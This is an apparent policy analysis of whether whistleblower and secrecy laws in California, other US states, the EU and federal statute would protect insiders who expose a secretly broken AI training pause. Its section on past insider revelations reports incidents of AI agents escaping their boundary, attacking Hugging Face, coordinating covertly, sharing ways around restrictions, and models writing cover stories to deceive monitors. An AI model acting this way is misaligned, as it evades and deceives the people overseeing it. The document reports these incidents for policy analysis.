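Neither law lists newspapers or the public as recipients for reports. This fits the rest of SB 53, which lets companies remove trade secrets from their published documents and keeps employees' reports confidential. An official can also check a claim before rivals hear of it. But the arrangement depends on the official acting on the report. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of AI company staff in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The result is hard to dismiss because it was unanimous, although people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The attorney general's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

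SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to attack their models in search of weaknesses or to evaluate the models' safety. Section 1102.5 already protected only employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors from the bill among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

Someone who has worked full-time for one company for years may persuade a court that they are really an employee. California law makes this easier by generally presuming that workers are employees unless the company shows otherwise. An embedded evaluator who works for an outside organisation is less likely to succeed. Ganz and Koch point out that a non-disclosure agreement can forbid evaluators from taking a concern even to the AI company's board. That is a problem if a pause relies on embedded evaluators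 to check compliance.

### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires every large developer to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. OpenAI's policy does not guarantee that a report will reach the board.

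The timetable is slow for a pause as short as Anthropic's six-week delay. If someone reported a breach in the first week, the directors might not hear of it until the delay was over.

Anonymity also protects employees less when few people know the secret. If thirty researchers work on a covert run and only five count as covered employees, the company can guess who reported it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify that person. It also found that the law lets covered employees use the channel in good faith but bans retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, so someone with an honest hunch could use the channel properly and still lose their job.

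### What happens to a company that retaliates

SB 53 lets covered employees sue over retaliation, with the same burden of proof as under section 1102.5. They can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. An order that restored the job within weeks could help an employee with a mortgage more than damages three years later. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

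The civil penalty for retaliation remains $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the framework. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre, but recognises that a lawsuit could cost the company much more. For instance, an engineer who lost unvested shares when dismissed could try to recover their value as damages. SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks, as the San Francisco Public Press pointed out, but a company that cancelled someone's shares because of a protected report would probably break the general ban on retaliation.

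### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties much like California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. That leaves New York's existing labour law, which is in some ways better than SB 53 because it protects contractors and covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring at least 50 victims. The labour law protects reports to supervisors and public bodies but not to newspapers.

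The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The act copies California's definition of a covered employee and its internal reporting channel, and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. It takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a framework until January 2028, so during 2027 a company could break a pause set out in its framework without violating that part of the law.

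Illinois may have gone further than California in protecting disclosures to the press, perhaps by accident. The same Act amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new law. METR observes that the amendment names no recipient, so it might protect someone who goes to a newspaper. No court has yet ruled on this, and a company would surely argue for a narrower reading. Most frontier AI research takes place outside Illinois.

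### Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The Directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

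The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person can go public if they have reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. An engineer who knew that officials were colluding with the company could rely on this last ground. These conditions come close to what the right-to-warn signatories asked for.

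The EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, and gained its powers to enforce the rules on frontier models in August 2026. Anyone can send it a report, but METR explains that only employees whose contracts come under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore report to the AI Office and still depend on Californian law to keep their job. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU Whistleblower Directive, though Britain has its own whistleblower statute.

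It is also unclear whether breaking a pause would breach the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company that kept its new model in the laboratory could argue that the Act did not apply. The counterargument is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which commits them to implementing their safety frameworks. But the code is voluntary, and an employee would need a lawyer to work out whether a company that broke its commitments under the code had also breached the Act.

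### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI company staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, though only for government employees. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

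In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add almost the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their version also covers contractors. A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad bipartisan draft that includes some whistleblower protections.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and Congress had still not finished the defence bill. Any that it does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

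The federal proposals would help an engineer report a broken pause because the engineer would not need to find a violation or estimate the number of likely victims. The engineer would still need to explain the danger, since proof that the company lied about stopping would show dishonesty but not necessarily danger.

The Great American AI Act could also weaken protection in California. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes what appears to be the same draft, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. If that suspended the duties in SB 53, section 1102.5 would survive but would no longer cover many of the violations employees can now report. The draft would also create federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, which could fill much of the gap because section 1102.5 covers violations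 of federal law too. The result would depend especially on whether a company had to follow its own published commitments.

### Securities law

Federal law already protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries, and in some cases employees of their contractors. It protects them when they report suspected fraud against shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules, to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win reinstatement and back pay.

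The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It does not cover someone who tells a manager and is fired before contacting the SEC. Someone who wins a retaliation claim can receive double back pay. Separately, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a $50 million penalty, that would be between $5 million and $15 million, enough to replace most engineers' lost shares.

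Dodd-Frank can protect employees of private companies as well as listed ones, because private companies can also defraud their investors. Sarbanes-Oxley generally applies only if the company is listed. This gives Google DeepMind's staff an advantage over staff at private AI companies, because DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

Under either Act, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken securities law. A secret training run might matter to investors because of its cost, or because its discovery could lead to lawsuits and new regulation. But the company could cynically argue that most shareholders would welcome the news that it was ahead of schedule. A law written to protect investors is therefore an unreliable way to enforce a pause.

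### One engineer, five sets of facts

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco keeps large training runs working at a large frontier developer. She finds that a run her employer has publicly paused restarted nine days ago under another name. She does not work on safety, and she wants to tell the attorney general.

If the pause was only a promise, breaking it violated no law, so section 1102.5 does not help the employee. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger, but she is probably not a covered employee. She could ask a colleague on the safety team to report the run, if the colleague could link it to such a danger. If the company fired her, she could argue that the dismissal violated public policy, but a judge would have to agree.

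Her position is much stronger if the company had written the pause into its published framework. Resuming the run would then violate SB 53, and she could report it like any other employee. The company might reply that it amended the framework on the day the run restarted and had 30 days under SB 53 to publish the material change. That argument might protect the company from a penalty, but she should still be protected, because she had no way of knowing about an unpublished amendment and her belief that the company had violated the law was still reasonable.

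A false public statement can have the same effect even if the pause appears nowhere in the framework. Suppose a spokesperson told reporters on day five that the run was still paused to protect the public from a dangerous model. That would be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. An earlier promise to stop would not count as false merely because the company later broke it. The company could defend itself by showing the spokesperson's statement was reasonable and made in good faith, perhaps because the spokesperson did not know about the run. The engineer would only need reasonable cause to believe the statement was a violation.

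If the company is listed and has told shareholders about the pause, she can add a securities claim. She would be wise to contact the SEC before telling her manager, so that Dodd-Frank protects her from the start. Rule 21F-17 would prevent the company from using her confidentiality agreement to stop her.

An employee who reports a broken pause is safest if a statute required the pause. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would protect her report, and would also protect her if she refused to work on the training run because the work would break the law. The federal immunity from trade-secret claims would cover her report if she made it in confidence. She might not have the same protection if the pause came from an international agreement that Congress had not written into domestic law.

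The table shows whether American whistleblower law would protect her in each case and compares her with other people who might know about the run.

| What the company did | The engineer tells the attorney general | A covered employee tells the attorney general | A contractor tells the attorney general | Any of them tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a promise | No | Only if the run poses a catastrophic danger | No | No |
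| Broke its published framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Made a false statement about managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misled investors | Yes | Yes | No, but a report to the SEC may qualify | No |
| Broke a statute requiring the pause | Yes | Yes | Only if that statute covers contractors | No, unless that statute allows it |

The employee may not know which row describes her case, because she can see the run on her screen but not what the company told its investors or whether its lawyers have amended the framework. METR advises people to consult a lawyer before reporting, even internally, and lists organisations that can help them find or pay for one. Consulting a lawyer takes time, which matters when the pause lasts only six weeks.

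An employee working in Paris under a French contract could report to the AI Office, and might eventually be protected if she went to the press. But if the company had only promised to pause, she too might struggle to show that it had broken any law.

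## What have AI company insiders revealed so far, and what did it cost them?

By December 2026, nobody had exposed a company for secretly breaking a promise to pause AI development. The first such promises were only a few months old, and perhaps no company had broken one. The best available evidence of how AI company staff would treat a broken pause is how they handled the many other secrets they could keep or reveal.

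To police a pause, outsiders need specific facts they can check, such as the date a forbidden run restarted or its project name. Insiders have revealed a few such facts, but far more often they have given warnings, from which the public learns little beyond how worried the insiders are.

### Public resignations

Most insiders who warned publicly under their own names did so as they left. At least four senior people quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and published an essay about the company in the New York Times, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). Both were well placed to judge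 their employers, but neither seems to have disclosed a hidden project or incident.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached many more people. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, and were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had spent three years in pretraining research at the two companies, so someone in his position might notice if a paused training run restarted. But as far as the news coverage shows, he was a whistleblower and not a leaker, because he described his own and his colleagues' fears without revealing secrets about any particular model.

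Coxon gave up his job by choice, and presumably any unvested shares. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, and there is no sign that the company punished either of them. Punishing them would have been odd, since Anthropic's own alignment lead wrote that September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Voicing a fear is not very risky when that many colleagues and some of their bosses share it.

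Coxon's warning still had a large political effect. Three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI equity in 2024, was also expected.

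One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that followed from the violations they reported. This would give insiders a reason to come forward with evidence, since a general warning cannot lead to a fine. Resignations like Coxon's lack such evidence, so a company can respond by agreeing that the risks are serious and carry on. It would have to confirm or deny a specific accusation, such as that it restarted a run on a particular date.

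When the right-to-warn letter came out in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described an established pattern in which idealistic employees speak out, through a reporter or an open letter, and the company dissolves their team in a reorganisation while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

### What anonymous staff have given away

Insiders who stay anonymous can reveal more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that staff were finding the newest models difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training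 new ones. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote out a "cover story" to satisfy the humans monitoring them.

That last claim comes closest to revealing a hidden fact, but an outsider cannot check it without a model name, a date or a test result. The existence of much stronger unreleased models was already known, because Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One of the more concrete details about training came from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Mills's two dozen sources also included people outside the companies. Even so, the story suggests that a reporter with good contacts can find out the mood inside a laboratory fairly quickly. Neither company is known to have dismissed anyone over the story.

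A more specific leak came on 1 September, when The Information described a secret technique behind OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, and the security concerns it had raised. Safety staff look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and they worried that the new design would make this harder. OpenAI released Astra two days later and only then acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable", as Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to Altman (Blumenthal (2026)). Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

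The timing of the leak is less encouraging for a pause. The public learned of the problem two days earlier than it otherwise would have. Companies take months to develop a model like Astra, so the technique had probably been in use for a good while before the leak.

Smaller pieces of information have come out too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an OpenAI staffer told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while" at the company. This was new, but the staffer gave no number, date or target. On 2 September, the congressman Greg Casar wrote to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking about reports that the company had run earlier tests with monitoring systems disconnected. Casar (2026) wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied those reports, so they may well have come from staff. He also had to ask Altman how many times the company's models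 had reached the internet without permission, though some OpenAI employees could presumably have given at least a rough answer.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to arrange commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

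OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It has not publicly said what information they mishandled or who received it.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied that they were the source of the Astra leak and argued that they had no reason to leak it, because the article had undermined their own efforts to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They also denied having any dealings with outsiders beyond what their jobs covered. The rest of the dispute is about three separate episodes.

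Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

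In a similar case, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). He replied that he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's case, which was unrelated to evaluators, OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She explained that her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

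The next day, OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it also said its investigators had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It praised the researchers' willingness to speak up. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still gave the same two accounts.

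Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders, but they disagree about whether the two had permission. Both sides could be partly right. A company can have a sensible rule about information and enforce it most eagerly against people who make trouble, and a sincere safety researcher can send an evaluator something he should have cleared first. To settle the question, outsiders would need to see what METR and the other groups received, what the written rules allowed at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by staff who did not work on safety. There is also a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. The three say that nobody at the company ever put this allegation to them, and that it rests on a mistaken assumption.

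Blumenthal's letter of 9 September cited a public post by Korbak in its passage about Astra being harder to monitor. Korbak's remarks had therefore reached Congress about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed him. There is no evidence that this influenced his dismissal.

By their own account, the three exposed no secret to the public, so they are not an example of a company punishing a leak. Their case matters for a pause mainly because it involved METR. Outside evaluators need staff to explain which logs exist and which are worth reading. If staff cannot tell which answers could get them fired, the careful ones will answer only the question asked. An employee who volunteered more would also have little legal protection, because METR is a private organisation and California's whistleblower laws do not list it as a recipient for reports.

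Wang thinks everyone still at OpenAI learned from the dismissals that they could be fired too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI disputes that, and seven weeks later Mills found plenty of people willing to talk. But they talked anonymously, and anonymous sources are harder to believe when a company flatly denies what they allege.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before, over its dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. In his account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it, and that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. If his account is accurate,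 even raising a concern with the company's own board could put an employee's job at risk.

### Incidents that outsiders revealed first

The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI's staff something specific to reveal, but Hugging Face disclosed it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the models were its own. A week later, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement, according to Fortune (2026).

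In an earlier letter, of 10 August, Casar (2026) noted that the intrusion seemed to have happened several days before OpenAI became aware of it. Staff could not have disclosed it before they noticed it, and they then had only days before the company announced it. It would therefore be unfair to treat this as simply a failure of insiders to speak.

Casar's September letter dates the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary to 26 May, eight weeks before the company's admission. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the company let its evaluations continue. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. None of the agents alerted a human. The people who saw the alerts may not have understood what they meant, just as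 an engineer might not recognise that a pause was being broken.

An abandoned German website is a better test, because OpenAI apparently knew about it. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been exchanging messages for weeks. The agents shared ways around their restrictions and used anonymity tools to hide their activity. According to Blumenthal, the researchers' findings suggest that OpenAI learned of this by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. The public heard about it in early September, so if the researchers are right, the secret lasted for at least nine weeks after people at OpenAI found out.

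The official investigation could not have filled that gap. Casar complained that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, relying on the New York Times, said they had a single week of data. Either way, they could not examine most of the agents' use of message boards, which had begun in May. METR itself listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

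Other incidents followed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that during its tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, identified another case. In late September the press reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Someone inside OpenAI might have tipped off the reporters, but no insider has said they did. Altman conceded that OpenAI had not disclosed incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

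### How readily do AI companies leak?

The record suggests that staff talk freely about their fears, while specific facts can stay hidden for weeks or months. Hundreds of people share the fears, so voicing them doesn't reveal who spoke and usually breaks no confidentiality agreement. Far fewer people would have known about the German website, and anyone who told a reporter about it would have broken such an agreement and been one of only a few suspects.

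The evidence for the second half is weaker than it looks, though. A list of incidents that outsiders revealed first can't show how often insiders keep quiet, because it leaves out every incident that insiders revealed first. The Astra leak is one of those, and there may be more. OpenAI's staff may also have expected the company to disclose the incidents in its own time, or may have thought that some strange posts on an old website were not worth risking their careers over. An engineer who watched executives lie about a pause would have a much better reason to speak. But a company planning a covert run could pick the people it trusted most, whereas the staff who knew about the rogue agents had learned of them by chance.

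The public record includes only the secrets that someone has exposed, so it can't show what share of all secrets insiders expose. Suppose that AI companies had 20 serious secrets in 2026, of which insiders exposed two and outsiders four. Insiders would have exposed a third of the known secrets but only a tenth of the total. If there had been only six secrets, the public record would look the same, but insiders would have exposed a third of the total.

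Reports to officials are nearly as hard to count. By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no report under its whistleblower provisions was publicly known. Perhaps nobody had made one, or perhaps the law's confidentiality rules had kept reports secret. The California attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year from January 2027, so outsiders should soon have at least a rough idea of how many there are.

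If the researchers have the dates right, the German website shows that an AI company can keep an embarrassing fact from the public for nine weeks, however incomplete the record is. That is longer than the six-week minimum of Anthropic's training delay and far longer than its 14-day wait. If a breach of either promise stayed hidden that long, it would come to light only after the promised period was over. Fear of the eventual scandal might still be enough to make the company keep its promise, but nobody would have found out about a breach in time to stop the run.

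## How does secrecy law silence people inside a state programme?

Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in October 2026 published a letter giving their side. An official who published a letter about a secret state programme could go to prison, and a judge would probably stop her from telling the jury why she did it.

Suppose the United States has agreed with another country to pause frontier AI training, and the president has secretly ordered one run to continue. An engineer at a US intelligence agency keeps the run's chips working. She knows about the agreement and wants to expose the breach. Secrecy law has limited what she can do since the day she was hired.

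### Clearance and compartments

Before an insider can see anything secret, investigators look into her finances, foreign contacts and private life, and her agency decides whether to grant her a security clearance. Clearances have three levels, based on how much damage a disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The levels are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage).

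She also signs a standard nondisclosure agreement, which binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. The agreement is more open than OpenAI's old exit agreement, because anyone can read the form and it states that she keeps her right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). But it also states that breaking it can be a crime.

An insider's security clearance doesn't entitle her to read everything classified at that level. Her agency must also give her access to each compartment her job requires. Special access programmes have tighter rules still, and officials may refuse to admit that they exist. For the most sensitive of these programmes, the defence secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

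The engineer can see that a large computing run is under way in her compartment, but she may not know what it is for. A diplomat who knows exactly what the agreement forbids may never hear of the run. If the engineer suspects that a secret annex to the agreement permits it, she can't ask the diplomat, because the question would disclose the run to someone outside the compartment.

A presidential order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. An employee who thinks officials have broken this rule can challenge the classification inside the government, but the order doesn't allow her to release the information herself.

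### Monitoring and review

Agencies log what their staff open, copy and print on classified networks, and run automatic checks on their criminal and financial records. In 2017, after a news site obtained a report, the National Security Agency (NSA) found that six people had printed it. One of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the site published its story.

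A more recent case also seems to depend on access records. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, and charged him with leaking to a reporter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), he allegedly repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his work.

Our engineer works on the run, so she wouldn't need to open anything unusual. But if the compartment has only thirty members, investigators would have few people to check.

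An agency can end an insider's career without proving anything in court. It can suspend her clearance on suspicion, which usually makes it impossible for her to do her job. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that an employment appeals board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

Resigning wouldn't free her to speak either. Former intelligence staff must submit books, articles and speeches about their work to their former agency before publication. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it first. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but the Supreme Court still upheld an order that made him submit future work and gave the government all his profits, in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). He had already received about $60,000 in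 advances.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court should address prior restraints on former govt employees*, the ruling did not decide what material agencies can demand to see, on what grounds they can refuse permission, or how quickly they must answer. The engineer could submit an article about the run, but the agency would refuse to clear it and would learn that she was thinking of talking.

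### What the Espionage Act forbids

No single US law bans every leak of classified information. According to Mulligan and Elsea's guide for Congress, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023), prosecutors use a patchwork of statutes, most often the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act mainly protects "national defense information", which the Supreme Court has read broadly since 1941 to cover military matters and related preparations.

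The Act can cover unclassified information, and a classification stamp does not prove that the Act applies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) notes that Congress has never defined "classified information" by law, and that the executive controls the classification system. In practice, a stamp is strong evidence, and the Act would almost certainly cover information about a secret AI programme run by an intelligence agency.

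The provision most relevant to the engineer is section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. It carries up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving such information to anyone not entitled to receive it, which includes reporters. What prosecutors must prove depends on how she does it:

- If she hands over a document, such as a log of the run, they must prove that she acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that she knew she was breaking the law.
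- If she describes the run from memory, they must also prove she had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country.

Talking is therefore a little safer than handing over logs, though a reporter is less likely to believe her without them. The extra requirement would be easy to meet in her case, because exposing a broken pause almost by definition helps the other country, which can then respond to the breach.

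Section 798 covers codes and communications intelligence and also carries up to ten years in prison. It would apply if she revealed, for example, that the agency was training the model on intercepted messages.

The penalties are much higher if she tells the other country directly. Under section 794, she could get life in prison for giving defence information to a foreign government with reason to believe that it would benefit that government. A death sentence is possible only in listed circumstances, such as when the leak gets an American agent killed or directly concerns nuclear weapons, war plans or a "major element of defense strategy". A prosecutor could argue that a secret frontier AI programme was such an element. A separate law makes it a crime for an official to give classified information to a foreign government's representative. An appeals court held in 1962 that prosecutors using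 this law need not show that the information was properly classified, so she could not defend herself by arguing that the government had classified the run only to hide its own breach.

A foreign government may not want the information. Nathan Laatsch worked in the division of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for disloyal staff, as Cullum (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He objected to the Trump administration and offered secrets to a friendly country. He copied material by hand, perhaps because he knew how the agency monitored its computers. But the FBI had received a tip and was running the dead drop where he left the material, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. A country that had signed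 a pause would have more reason to listen to an insider, but it might also suspect a trap.

### Why a good motive is no defence

Mulligan and Elsea found that no court had ever acquitted a leaker because the public interest justified the disclosure. The main reason is that guilt under the Act depends on what a person knew or had reason to believe, not on why she acted, so judges tend to exclude evidence of motive as irrelevant. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked him why he had done it. The prosecution objected, and the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, so the case did not settle the question of motive.

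Leakers have also argued that Congress meant the Act only for spies. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1988, when it upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a defence magazine. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive about what would harm national security, since they see only part of the relevant information. Few cases test the law, because defendants who face several ten-year charges usually plead guilty in return for a shorter sentence.

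Kitrosser and Schulz (2021) argue that the courts have never properly considered whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the government to prosecute people who leak matters of great public interest to reporters. They say the first courts to hear such cases relied on precedents that did not fit, and later courts cited those decisions. They may be right, and the Supreme Court could one day agree, but an engineer who relied on this argument would risk years in prison.

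The defences that remain are narrow. A whistleblower could argue that the information was not closely held, or that its release could not have done any damage. Prosecutors reduced the charges against Thomas Drake, an NSA official, after it emerged that much of what he had disclosed was already public. The same defence wouldn't help someone who revealed a covert programme, because such a programme is deliberately kept secret.

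### The sentences

The table shows how courts have punished six people who disclosed classified information. Only the first three said they wanted to inform the public. Newsday's *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026) reported the last case, which is from December 2026.

| Person | Disclosure | Apparent motive | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, army analyst | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records, to WikiLeaks | To start a public debate about American wars and diplomacy | 35 years (2013); President Obama shortened it, and she served about seven |
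| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian election hacking, to a news site | To tell the public something she thought it should know | 5 years 3 months (2018) |
| Daniel Hale, former air force analyst | Documents on drone strikes, to a reporter | Opposition to the strikes | 3 years 9 months (2021) |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Intelligence documents, to an online chat group | Mainly to impress his friends | 15 years (2024) |
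| David Petraeus, former CIA director | Notebooks, to his biographer | To help with the book | Two years' probation and a $100,000 fine (2015) |
| John Bolton, former national security adviser | Classified information, to relatives | Not whistleblowing | 6 months (2026) |

Judges have discretion, so motive can still influence a sentence, but it clearly isn't the only influence. The volume of material and the leaker's rank also seem to matter. Winner leaked one document and got more than five years, while two very senior officials got six months or less. If the engineer gave a newspaper one document about the run, her case would be most like Winner's or Hale's, so four or five years is a reasonable guess. The sentence could easily be longer if the government persuaded the judge that she had damaged the country's position against a rival.

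### The lawful channels

The engineer can report the run without committing a crime if she chooses one of a short list of recipients. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the route that Congress created in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

1. She takes her complaint to an inspector general, either her own agency's or the one for the whole intelligence community.
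2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and amounts to an "urgent concern".
3. If so, it goes to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.
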